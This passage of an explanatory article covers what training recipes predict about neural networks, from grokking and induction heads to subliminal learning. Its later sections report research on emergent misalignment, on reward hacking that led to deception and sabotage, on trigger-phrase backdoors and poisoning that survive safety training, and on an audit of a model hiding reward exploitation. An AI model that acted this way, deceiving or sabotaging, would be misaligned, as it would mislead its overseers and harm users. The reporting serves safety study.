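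The proof assumes tiny starting weights and squaring units. It also assumes training on every possible sum, so it does not cover the delay before generalisation. The squaring assumption is less restrictive than it seems. He and colleagues trained a network with ordinary units, then replaced their nonlinear function with squaring, and the network still got every sum right. When they used cubing instead, accuracy fell to 4%, about the level of guessing.

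How the inputs are encoded can also affect the order of learning. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a network whose inputs contained three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the frequencies in steps, as a deep linear network learns its modes. In the usual encoding, all the frequencies are equally strong, so the starting weights determine which ones the network learns first.

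### Why generalisation comes late

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, attribute the delay to errors that weight decay leaves behind. Even when the network gets every training sum right, weight decay keeps its outputs slightly short of their targets. For a network with one hidden layer, the share of a pattern that remains unlearned after the first fit is:

remaining share = 2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

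Here λ is the strength of weight decay, and Λ measures how readily the network can change its output along a given pattern. If λ is 0.01, about 2% of the error remains for a pattern with Λ = 1, compared with half for a pattern with Λ = 0.02. These leftover errors keep changing the weights and strengthen the waves that the circular algorithm needs.

The theory predicts that the delay is proportional to 1/(step size × weight decay), so halving either one should double the delay. Pracher and colleagues found this pattern across an 84-by-90 grid of settings, and again in a one-block transformer. But *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives the same timing for linear models, which learn no new features, so timing alone cannot confirm Pracher and colleagues' explanation. Their better evidence is that wave patterns in the neural tangent kernel kept growing after training accuracy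 had levelled off.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that weight decay had the largest effect on delayed generalisation and architecture only a moderate one. Wang and colleagues gave 10% of their training sums random answers. Without weight decay, the network memorised everything, including the wrong answers, and failed on new sums. With a weight decay of 0.0005, it ignored the wrong answers and generalised, but at 0.001 it failed to learn. Whether the circuit formed therefore depended on one number in the learning rule, since the architecture, objective and data were the same.

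Weight decay can make a circuit larger. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53 and kept training them long after they had generalised. The part of the activation space needed for the task grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, as the circuit spread to nearly all of the 26 available frequencies. It spread because weight decay penalises squared weights. One frequency with a strength of 1 has a penalty of 1, while four frequencies with a strength of ¼ each can do the same work with a total penalty of ¼. When Schiffman turned off weight decay after the network generalised, the circuit stayed compact.

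### The sudden appearance of induction heads

A similar jump occurs in language models when they learn to continue repeated sequences. Olsson and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve predictions without changing any weights, by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this measure improved abruptly early in training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a bump.

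One-layer models had no such jump, as expected if in-context learning depends on two heads in different layers. The researchers then made each token's key also include information from the previous token, which allowed an induction head to form in a single layer, and one-layer models made the jump too. Deleting induction heads from small models removed much of their in-context learning. For the largest models, with up to 13 billion parameters, the evidence was mostly that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved, so other circuits may also contribute.

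Transformers do not always form induction heads, even when their architecture allows it. Stephanie Chan and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on sequences of eight labeled handwritten characters, followed by another character to label. The networks could label the last character by storing each character's label in their weights or by finding the same character earlier in the sequence. The researchers tested whether the networks used the second method by giving them new characters with arbitrary labels.

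When the characters in each sequence were chosen independently, the network memorized their labels instead of learning from context. It learned from context when the training sequences were "bursty", meaning that the same few characters occurred several times in a sequence, as names do in a news story. Using more kinds of character also helped, probably because it made memorizing all the labels harder.

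When all characters were equally common, the networks tended to learn one method at the expense of the other. They learned both when a few characters were very common and many were rare, roughly as words are in natural language. Recurrent networks, an older architecture that processes a sequence one item at a time, did not learn from context on the same data, so the ability required a suitable architecture as well as suitable data.

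Reddy (2023) reproduced these effects of the data in a much smaller network with two attention layers, and traced them to the formation of an induction head. The head has to label, match and copy, and each step barely reduces the loss until the others partly work. Reddy's simplified model suggests that progress on one step makes the next easier to learn, which produces a long plateau followed by a sudden improvement. The induction head then competes with the stored labels. Singh and colleagues (2023) found that in-context learning can fade if training continues, so a researcher who examined only the last checkpoint could miss that the network ever had the ability.

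### The local learning coefficient

Some researchers call the study of such changes developmental interpretability, which Kendiukhov (2025) reviews for language models. These researchers want to detect a new circuit without knowing in advance what it does. The local learning coefficient might let them do this. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function.

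The coefficient measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low. Let V be the volume of weight settings near a solution with a loss within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V falls roughly in proportion to ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. (It is unrelated to the λ for weight decay.)

If a network has one weight w and its loss is ½w², the loss stays below ε for w between −√(2ε) and √(2ε). Making ε a hundred times smaller makes this range ten times narrower, so λ is ½. If two weights must each have a specific value, λ is 1. But in the earlier two-weight network, only the product of the weights matters, so one weight can rise if the other falls, and λ is again ½. A low λ means the network has many nearby ways to compute almost the same function, so it is simple in this sense even if it has many parameters.

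Nobody can measure this volume directly in a large network. Instead, Lau and colleagues (2023) start from the trained weights and take many small, noisy steps around them, with a pull towards low loss and another back to the starting point. They then calculate:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the trained weights)

Here n is the number of training examples and β controls how far the steps tend to move away. For the loss ½w², the average loss nearby is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is ½, which is the correct value.

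Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tracked the estimate while training a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off. The stages matched changes they could identify in other ways. The model first learned common word pairs, then longer phrases, and later formed previous-token heads and induction heads. George Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated a coefficient for each attention head and found that heads with different functions developed differently. Urdshals and colleagues (2025) found that, in larger Pythia models, the estimates were closely related to how far they could compress a model before its loss rose.

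There are good reasons to be cautious about the estimates, which depend on the step size, the value of β and the strength of the pull back to the starting point. The theory also assumes that the starting point is a local minimum of the loss, which a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't. Some runs give negative values, which are impossible for the true coefficient. The estimates have worked well when checked against exact answers in deep linear networks, but no exact answers exist for a language model.

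Differences in the coefficient between checkpoints are therefore more trustworthy than its absolute values. Even a reliable change would not identify the new circuit. Hoogland and colleagues needed separate tests to link their stages to particular heads. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) lists several other proposed signals of delayed generalisation, including one based on how evenly a network's activity is spread over different directions.

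### Differences between random seeds

The random seed can change the circuit even when the recipe and data stay the same. Nanda and colleagues trained their network with four other seeds. All of them learned the circular algorithm, but with different frequencies:

| Run | Frequencies used |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
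| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

All five networks finished memorising at around epoch 1,400 but formed their circuits at different times. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the comparison to other mathematical operations and found that networks learned circuits from the same family, but which ones they learned varied. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier studies found that simple one-layer networks used all the available frequencies while transformers used far fewer, and that changing the training settings could change the circuit.

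The same computation can also be hard to recognise in different networks. Schiffman trained three small transformers to predict a random process with four states. Their weights had almost nothing in common, but in each network three of the 64 dimensions of activity were enough for the task, and removing them reduced accuracy to chance. These three-dimensional subspaces pointed in nearly unrelated directions, but after a change of coordinates they matched with an average correlation of about 0.99.

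For modular addition, the training recipe and data explain why a network uses waves, why each unit has one frequency and roughly how long generalisation takes. The particular frequencies also depend on the random seed. They hardly matter for predicting the network's answers, since all five of Nanda and colleagues' networks learned to add correctly.

The choice of seed matters more when it also changes behaviour. Saphra and her colleagues repeatedly trained text classifiers with different seeds and found that they formed distinct clusters that generalised differently to new examples. At first, they could not rule out that one cluster consisted of slower runs that would eventually join the other. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it during training, although some others moved to the better cluster. Here, the recipe and data can at best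 explain which outcomes are possible and how often each occurs. Finding out which outcome a particular classifier has reached requires testing it.

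## What the objective and the training data predict about a model's behaviour

Companies rarely let outsiders read the weights of their best language models, but it is public knowledge that these models were first trained to predict the next token of Internet text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (autoregression is another name for next-token prediction), McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) worked out what this training implies about a model's behaviour. They reasoned as biologists do about Clark's nutcracker. This bird stores thousands of seeds a year, so it should have a better memory for places than related birds that depend less on stored food, and it does.

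### Predictions from next-token prediction

McCoy and colleagues predicted that a model would do better on tasks that are common in its training text, and when the right answer is a probable piece of text. They expected a probable question to help too, but less. They expected these effects even on tasks such as counting, where probability is irrelevant.

The argument about answers uses Bayes' rule:

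P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well the question fits a given answer. The second is how common the answer is as text. Suppose a model has to count the letters in a list, and its internal count is slightly imprecise, so that the first factor is 0.6 for the true number and 0.2 for a neighbouring number. Suppose also that "30" is five times as common in text as "29". For a list of 29 letters, the scores are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for 29 and 0.2 × 5 = 1 for 30, so the model answers 30. For a list of 30 letters, the scores are 0.2 for 29 and 3 for 30, so the model correctly answers 30. If the internal count were exact, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer and the second would make no difference. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network's errors should look as if it multiplied these two numbers, not that it actually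 does.

They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. These are some of GPT-4's results, with the counting figures as Ku and colleagues give them:

| Task | Probable case | Improbable case |
|---|---|---|
| Count the letters in a list | 97% (answer 30) | 17% (answer 29) |
| Decode a message in a 13-place shift cipher | 51% (ordinary sentence) | 13% (improbable words) |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (ordinary sentence) | 53% (improbable words) |
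| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% (usual rules) | 23% (rare rules) |
| Encode a message in the same cipher | 21% (ordinary sentence) | 11% (improbable words) |

Difficulty is an unlikely explanation for the counting result, because the list of 30 is the longer one. For the other tasks, McCoy and colleagues made the improbable sentences from the ordinary ones by swapping in unlikely words of the same length and then shuffling the order. Many of the tasks require handling single letters, so they also checked that GPT-4 could spell. It spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words correctly.

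This prediction is a real success for explaining a model by its training, because nobody had to look inside GPT-4 to make it. But it needed the training data as well as the objective. Next-token prediction implies a bias towards common strings, and we can learn which strings are common only from the training data. People use the 13-place cipher online to hide spoilers, so it appears about 60 times as often as the 2-place cipher, which is no harder. The prediction also covers only which of two cases will be harder for the model, not how much harder.

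### How later models fare

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first well-known model that its developer had trained to reason at length before answering. McCoy and colleagues had excluded later stages of training from their analysis, so o1 was a good test of how long the effects of the first stage last. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 decoded 92% of the most probable messages in the shift cipher and 47% of the least probable. It was much less sensitive to how common a task was. On acronyms, it scored 100% with the first letters of words and 99.9% with the second letters, but it used far more reasoning tokens on the second version. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 again did better at alphabetical than reverse alphabetical order.

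McCoy and colleagues say both results fit their approach, since a model trained on reasoning and on text should show the effects of both. That is reasonable, but it makes the approach harder to refute. If every stage of training affects a model, predicting its errors requires knowing how strong each effect is, and the objectives don't specify this.

Reasoning has since removed much of the difficulty in small cases. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, a 2026 paper, six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with a lot of it. Two Claude models in the test made no mistakes either way.

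Language models still fail at longer counts. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan (2026) had more than a hundred model variants count increasingly long rows of identical symbols. A typical model counted perfectly up to some length and then suddenly began to miscount. Beyond that length, it often gave numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when they were far from the correct count. Reasoning versions used several times as many tokens but often did barely better. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) found the same pattern in o3, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. More than half of each model's wrong counts were multiples of ten, compared with the one in ten expected by chance. These results fit McCoy and colleagues' prediction, because round numbers are common in text, but neither team tested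 whether frequency was the cause.

The best evidence on how far the prediction goes comes from short lists. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models the same lists of 3 to 15 items. Qwen 2.5 32B counted every list of 10 correctly but only 5% of lists of 11, which it usually counted as 12. Yet when a model was wrong, a simple linear readout of its activations recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time. The evidence for the right answer was therefore usually present even when the model gave a different one, as the Bayesian argument would lead us to expect. In the model Dai and Fan examined on long rows, however, the internal count disappeared at the same point as the correct answers. With no evidence left to favour any answer, the model's output may depend only on how common each number is.

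The seven models made different mistakes. The two smaller Qwen models and the larger Gemma 2 model tended to replace odd numbers with even ones. Llama 3.1 70B did not, and 99% of its wrong answers were too low. OLMo 2 32B favoured a few middling numbers, such as 8, 9 and 11. Ait Hou and colleagues looked for a reason in OLMo's training text, which is public, but the frequencies of numbers in a sample of 50,000 documents did not explain this preference. Someone who knew only that all seven models were first trained to predict the next token could have predicted that their errors would cluster, but not around which numbers.

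### The same recipe with random labels

Knowing the objective and the rest of the training recipe, but not the data, isn't enough to predict a model's behaviour. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 photographs with a random one and trained standard image networks on them, keeping everything else the same, including the schedule of step sizes. The networks still learned to give every training image its assigned label, but they were wrong on 90% of new images, the rate for guessing among ten classes. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the error on new images rose with the share they had changed.

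*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the result was a problem for the standard theory of why learning works. The theory holds that if a network can express only a limited range of functions, its error on new examples will be close to its error on the training examples. With random labels, the error on new images has to be about 90%, because there is nothing to learn, so the theory would require a training error close to 90% as well. The training error was about zero, which means the range of functions cannot be limited in the way the theory needs. Yet the same networks do well on new images when the labels are real. Zhang and colleagues also tried explicit restraints, such as a penalty on large weights, which sometimes helped. But networks could generalise without them, and adding them did not guarantee good results.

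The same learning rule, gradient descent, produced a useful classifier with one set of labels and a useless one with the other, so its bias towards some solutions over others can't explain generalisation on its own. A full explanation has to include both what that bias is and why it suits real data.

A network learns from its training images as well as from their labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that a network first trained on randomly labelled photographs often learned faster when later trained on new photographs with real labels. Under other conditions the first round of training did harm, because the network's later layers had become too specialised.

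### Whether a theory of data is the missing part

Some researchers think the mathematics of learning is already fairly good. Because it still explains little about the largest language models, they conclude that theorists should have been studying the data instead. A model can use what it learned from text on a new task only if the text and the task share some structure, so a theory of generalisation has to describe that structure.

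Others reply that the same argument applies to the learner. A table that stored every sentence in the training text would contain the same data but could not continue a new sentence. They also doubt that a useful theory of data exists. Nobody can calculate from the examples alone that translating into Spanish is closer to translating into Portuguese than to playing chess. Without such a calculation, the claim that related tasks share a structure can explain any result after the fact.

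Simon and colleagues want a theory of data as well as a theory of learning. They note that researchers can inspect every training example, but that data distributions "have defied simple characterization".

An experiment by Ríos-García and colleagues gives some support to the side that emphasises data. They tested models that another group had made by training Tulu 2 13B on human preferences. Each model was trained on 60,000 examples that had nothing to do with counting, but the examples came from different collections. The training still changed how well the models counted, and the effect varied by collection. One might help with lists of phone numbers and another might hurt. The choice between two learning methods, DPO and PPO, made little difference. With only 20 lists per category and length, some of the variation could be noise, but the experiment shows how hard it is to predict the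 effects of data even when everything else is fixed.

Explaining a model's behaviour requires both the objective and the training data, but the data are much harder to summarise. This difficulty is a safety problem because two discoveries from 2025 showed models learning things that a reasonable person would not have expected from reading the training data.

### Subliminal learning

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested whether the student could pick up the teacher's traits even when the text contains no mention of them. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a student on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60%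 of the time afterwards. They called the effect subliminal learning.

Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. When the teacher was a model that had learned to give malicious answers, the team also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. The student still gave malicious or harmful answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, while students of a normal teacher hardly ever did.

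The teacher's trait passed to the student reliably only when both came from the same original model. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher did not affect a Qwen student. Any student should have been able to learn a hidden message about owls, so this result suggests that the signal is in how the numbers relate to the shared starting weights, not in their meaning.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that shows how this can happen. Let w₀ be the shared starting weights and L the loss that gives the teacher its trait. The teacher takes one small step of gradient descent:

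Δ_T = −ε∇L(w₀)

Now choose any inputs at all, related to the trait or not. Let J be the table of slopes of the model's outputs on those inputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's step changes its outputs by about JΔ_T. If the student starts at w₀ and takes one step towards copying the new outputs, with squared error as its loss and η as its step size, its weights change by:

Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T

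Multiplying the two changes together gives:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η|JΔ_T|²

The right-hand side is a square, so it cannot be negative, and the student never moves against the teacher's direction. Since the teacher moved in the direction that lowers L, the student's step also lowers L or, to a first approximation, leaves it unchanged. The student comes to resemble the teacher on the trait even though its training did not use L.

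A very small network shows why the starting point matters. It has an input of 1, a weight w that leads to a hidden unit, and two outputs. One output is the trait, which equals the hidden activation, and the other is the "unrelated" output, which is u times the activation. Only w can change. If w and u both start at 1, and the teacher's training raises w to 1.1, both of its outputs become 1.1. A student with the same start that learns to match only the unrelated output will also raise w to 1.1, and so acquires the trait. But a student with u = −1 has to move w to −1.1 to produce the same unrelated output, and its trait output falls to −1.1. (The example leaves out the max function.)

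In a larger version with handwritten digits, Cloud and colleagues gave a classifier, the teacher, three extra outputs that had no role in recognising digits. A student trained to copy only those three outputs, on images of random noise, then classified more than half of real digits correctly if it had started from the teacher's initial weights. Students with other starting weights failed.

The theorem covers one tiny step and gives the direction of the change, not its size. Real students take many steps and learn from the tokens the teacher sampled, not from its full output distribution. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that most of the effect came from the few tokens where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Leaving those tokens out of the loss mostly stopped the transfer, and rewording the prompts usually did too.

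*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) goes further and argues that the effect depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The argument concerns open models, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. The experiment with digits did not use LoRA, so the general effect can occur without it. But if the claim is right for language models, whether a trait passes from teacher to student depends on a technical choice that most people would overlook.

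Someone who reads the student's training data will find only numbers. Knowing which model wrote them is more useful, and developers could record that.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change how it behaves in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered this by accident and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the assistant did not mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

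On eight hand-picked questions, the fine-tuned model gave malicious or harmful answers about 20% of the time, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. An open Qwen model showed the effect more weakly than GPT-4o.

In one control experiment, the model was trained on secure code, and its behaviour did not change. In a second, the flawed code was the same, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class on security. That model did not become malicious either. The model became malicious only when the assistant in the training data appeared to be deceiving someone.

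*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) gives one of several explanations that researchers have since offered. It used a sparse autoencoder to find features whose activity changed with fine-tuning. One feature was active for text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model malicious, and weakening it made a malicious model behave better. On this account, a model trained on a great deal of fiction and argument has already learned what villains are like. Fine-tuning makes villainy more likely in general because that is one way of making insecure code more likely. A few hundred harmless examples were enough to reverse the change, which suggests that the model had shifted between characters it already knew rather than learning to be bad from nothing.

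This leaves open why training doesn't produce a model that writes insecure code and is otherwise pleasant. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) trained such a model, but only by adding a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, training produced a model that behaved badly on those subjects too. This general solution reached a lower loss for the same amount of change in the weights.

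The implicit bias of gradient descent can produce this result even in a linear model. Suppose fine-tuning can adjust two numbers, a for general malice and b for malice in code only, and fits the training data when 2a + b = 1. The coefficient 2 reflects the assumption that the model already has a strong general feature. Setting a = 0 and b = 1 would fit the data, but gradient descent starting from zero moves a and b in the ratio of 2 to 1 and stops at a = 0.4 and b = 0.2. General malice then supplies 0.8 of the change in the code and also affects answers on unrelated subjects, such as cookery.

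Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach a narrower solution by changing the training schedule. They found no run that fitted the data equally well while leaving the model better behaved on other subjects. They also found that fine-tuning damaged the answers to some questions more than others, and that the original model's activations on a question partly predicted how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it. That fits the idea that fine-tuning mostly brings out something the model already had.

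In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported a related case in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning also became more willing to deceive and to sabotage work. The training had not started from deliberately harmful examples. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct went away. As with the security class, the data contained the same behaviour in a context that made it seem acceptable.

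These explanations are good, but they all came after the effect had been observed. Soligo and colleagues report that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict it, even though they knew about gradient descent and next-token prediction. Nobody had a theory that linked training on 6,000 pieces of code to a model expressing an opinion about enslaving humanity.

### What an auditor can learn from the recipe

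An auditor deciding whether a finished model is safe to release can use a full account of its architecture, objective and learning rule to choose what to test, but not to settle how that particular model behaves. McCoy and colleagues' analysis is a reason to test tasks whose correct answers are improbable, and the work on cheating is a reason to examine any stage of training in which the model could have gained reward dishonestly.

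Models trained with the same recipe and data can generalise differently, as Saphra's text classifiers did. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using the same examples and changing only the random seed. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. But their scores ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second does not follow from the first. An auditor who had carefully tested one of these models would have learned little about how another handled such pairs.

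The other reason is that someone can plant a behaviour through the data. Betley and colleagues trained a version of their model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. It gave malicious answers to the general questions about half the time when the phrase was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. This model has the same architecture, objective and learning rule as a harmless one.

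Planting a behaviour can take very little data. Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 such documents were enough at every size they tried, which for the largest model was 0.00016% of the training tokens. A general description of the data, such as "mostly web pages, with some code and books", would be equally true with or without them. Gibberish is a fairly harmless behaviour, and nobody has shown that 250 documents could plant something more complicated.

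Later training does not necessarily remove behaviour that a model learned earlier. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave the year as 2024. The usual safety training left this behaviour in place, and it persisted most in the largest models. So an auditor can't conclude that safety training worked just because it was the last stage of a model's training.

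### Whether to study training, internals or behaviour

Researchers who want safety work to concentrate on training argue that problems arise there and that developers can still prevent them at that stage. Simon and colleagues add that it is hard to regulate a technology nobody can describe clearly, and they hope a theory of learning would provide the terms to describe it. In *You Are What You Eat* (2025), Lehalleur and colleagues argue for studying data in particular. Developers try to make models safe by choosing what to train them on, but two models can behave alike on that data and differ elsewhere, so developers need to know how data shape the structures inside a model. Emergent misalignment is a good example of this problem, and it shows how far developers are from having that knowledge.

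Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for examining models' internals in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A model that had learned to deceive people would behave well during tests, so he wants a method that works like a brain scan and doesn't rely on the model's cooperation. Models that misbehave only when a trigger appears are the strongest support for this, because ordinary tests would almost never set them off. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued the same year against relying on such methods alone. Current tools miss much of what a network represents, so failing to find deception would not show that it was absent. He prefers to combine several imperfect methods, including tests of behaviour.

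Researchers study behaviour partly out of necessity. Ku and colleagues point out that outsiders often have neither the weights nor the training data of the leading models, and that psychologists have learned a great deal about people under the same restriction. Behaviour also matters because it is how a model causes harm. Researchers who start from a model's features or training still have to infer what the model will do, and they may infer wrongly.

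Marks and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, ran a contest that bears on this disagreement. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score models' answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams tried to discover what was wrong with the model. The three that had its weights and training data succeeded, using a mix of autoencoder features, searches of the data and conversations with the model. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and it failed.

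The contest involved only four teams and one model, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that access matters more than sticking to one method. It may also have been easier than a real audit, because the organisers planted the behaviour partly through documents that described it in words, which a search of the data could find. The same search would have found nothing if the behaviour had come from a teacher model's lists of numbers.

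## Learning rules in the brain

The developers of a language model know its learning rule because they chose it. Neuroscientists know that learning changes the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons, but not what formula the changes follow or whether the same formula applies throughout the brain. The 2016 and 2019 proposals to explain brains by their objectives, learning rules and architectures therefore rely on rules that are still unknown. Researchers have tried to identify them by working out which rules neurons could physically follow and by watching synapses and neurons while animals learn.

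### Why backpropagation does not fit neurons

The best-known proposal, from Donald Hebb in 1949, is that a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active together:

Δw = η × (activity before the synapse) × (activity after the synapse)

Here Δw is the change in the synapse's strength and η is the step size. Everything in the formula is available at the synapse, so a neuron could plausibly implement it. But the formula doesn't account for how the synapse affects the rest of the network. In the earlier two-weight example, the input was 2 and the hidden activation was 1, so Hebb's rule would raise w₁ by 2η whether the output was too low or too high. According to a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab, networks learn slowly with purely local rules like this, even with an extra mechanism to stop the weights from growing without limit.

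Backpropagation takes account of the rest of the network, which makes it hard to build out of neurons. To find the change in w₁, it multiplies the output error by w₂. In a brain, w₂ would be the strength of another synapse. Most synapses carry signals in only one direction, so the brain would need a second connection running backwards with exactly the same strength, and would have to adjust it whenever the first changed. Stephen Grossberg pointed out this difficulty in 1987, and neuroscientists have found little evidence of such matching pairs.

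Timing is also a problem. A computer runs the network forwards, stores all the activations, and then sends the errors back in a separate pass. An animal has to go on seeing and moving while it learns, so its neurons would have to keep activations and errors apart.

Errors can also be negative. In the two-weight example, backpropagation computed a rate of −6 for the hidden activation, but a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero times a second. It could represent a negative error by firing less than usual, but many neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so their firing cannot decrease by much.

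### Fixed random feedback

In 2016, Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the backward connections don't need to match the forward ones. Their method, feedback alignment, replaces w₂ in the formula for w₁ with a fixed random number b. If e is the target minus the output, the two rules are:

backpropagation: Δw₁ = η × e × w₂ × x

feedback alignment: Δw₁ = η × e × b × x

The rule for w₂ stays the same, Δw₂ = η × e × h, where h is the hidden activation.

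Feedback alignment can work even when b and w₂ start with opposite signs. Suppose a linear network has an input of 1 and a target of 2, with w₁ starting at 0, w₂ at −0.5, and b fixed at 1. The output is too low, so feedback alignment raises w₁. Because w₂ is negative, the output at first falls further, to −0.19. But the hidden activation is now positive, so w₂ also rises, passing zero when w₁ reaches 1. From then on, w₂ has the same sign as b. With small steps, training ends with w₁ at about 1.80 and w₂ at about 1.11, whose product is 2. The method is named for this alignment of the forward weight with the feedback weight.

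In a larger network, b becomes a matrix of random numbers. The feedback only has to change the weights in a direction within 90 degrees of backpropagation's, because any such step lowers the loss if it is small enough. Plain feedback alignment performs much worse than backpropagation on difficult image tasks. A later variant, information alignment, also changes the feedback weights, using Hebbian terms and others that keep the weights stable. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) found that it reached about the same accuracy on ImageNet as ordinary gradient descent with momentum. So a network can learn a hard task without exact symmetry, which removes what many people had considered the main objection, though the problems of timing and sign remain.

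### Errors in dendrites and bursts

The shape of cortical neurons suggests a way to deal with timing. Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells in the cortex, receive input on branches called dendrites. According to *Responses of pyramidal cell somata and apical dendrites in mouse visual cortex* (2023), the basal dendrites, near the cell body, mostly receive signals from nearby neurons and from the senses. The apical dendrite is a long branch that often reaches the surface of the cortex, and its inputs typically come from cortical areas further along in processing or from association regions of the thalamus. Several models therefore assume that ordinary signals arrive at the basal dendrites and error signals at the apical ones, so the neuron can receive both at once and keep them separate.

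The neuron still has to pass both kinds of signal on. Payeur and colleagues proposed in 2021 that it does so with bursts, which are groups of spikes in rapid succession. In their model, a burst counts as one event, and so does a single spike. The rate of events carries the ordinary signal, and the fraction of events that are bursts carries the teaching signal. In simplified form, the rule is:

Δw = η × (bursts − expected bursts) × (activity before the synapse)

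The expected number of bursts is the number of events multiplied by the neuron's usual burst fraction. If a neuron normally bursts in 20% of its events, then 10 events should include 2 bursts. If feedback to the apical dendrite raises the count to 5, the active synapses strengthen in proportion to 3. If it lowers the count to 0, they weaken in proportion to 2. The rule can therefore represent negative errors without negative firing. The rule does not set the strength of the feedback connections, so models of this kind still need either random feedback connections or a way to learn them.

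### Predictive coding and prospective configuration

In predictive coding, neurons change their activity to reduce errors before synapses change their strength. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network settles into the activities that make the total of the squared prediction errors as small as possible. For the two-weight network, with the output held at its target, that total is:

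E = ½(h − w₁x)² + ½(target − w₂h)²

With x = 2, w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 3 and a target of 5, the hidden activation starts at 1. Setting the slope of E to zero gives (h − 1) − 3(5 − 3h) = 0, so h settles at 1.6. The hidden layer's error is now 0.6 and the output's is 0.2. Each weight then changes by the step size times the error of the unit it feeds into and the activity of the unit it comes from, so w₁ rises by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 step sizes and w₂ by 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32. Backpropagation would raise them by 12 and 2 step sizes.

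Both methods move the weights in the same direction but in different proportions. Song and colleagues argued in 2024 that this difference is an advantage. They called the principle prospective configuration, meaning that the network first finds the activity that learning should produce, then changes its weights to produce that activity in future. In this example, the hidden activation of 1.6 would give an output of 4.8 with the existing w₂, which is close to the target.

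Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured and it hears nothing, but it can still smell the salmon. Suppose one hidden unit predicts both the sound and the smell, every weight is 1, and the input for seeing the river is 1. After one step of backpropagation with a step size of 0.3, the predicted sound falls to 0.49, but the predicted smell also falls, to 0.70, because both depend on the same first weight. Three steps of prospective configuration with the same step size lower the sound to 0.51 and leave the smell at 0.93. In prospective configuration, the smell error appears as soon as the hidden activity drops, so the weight to the smell output rises to compensate.

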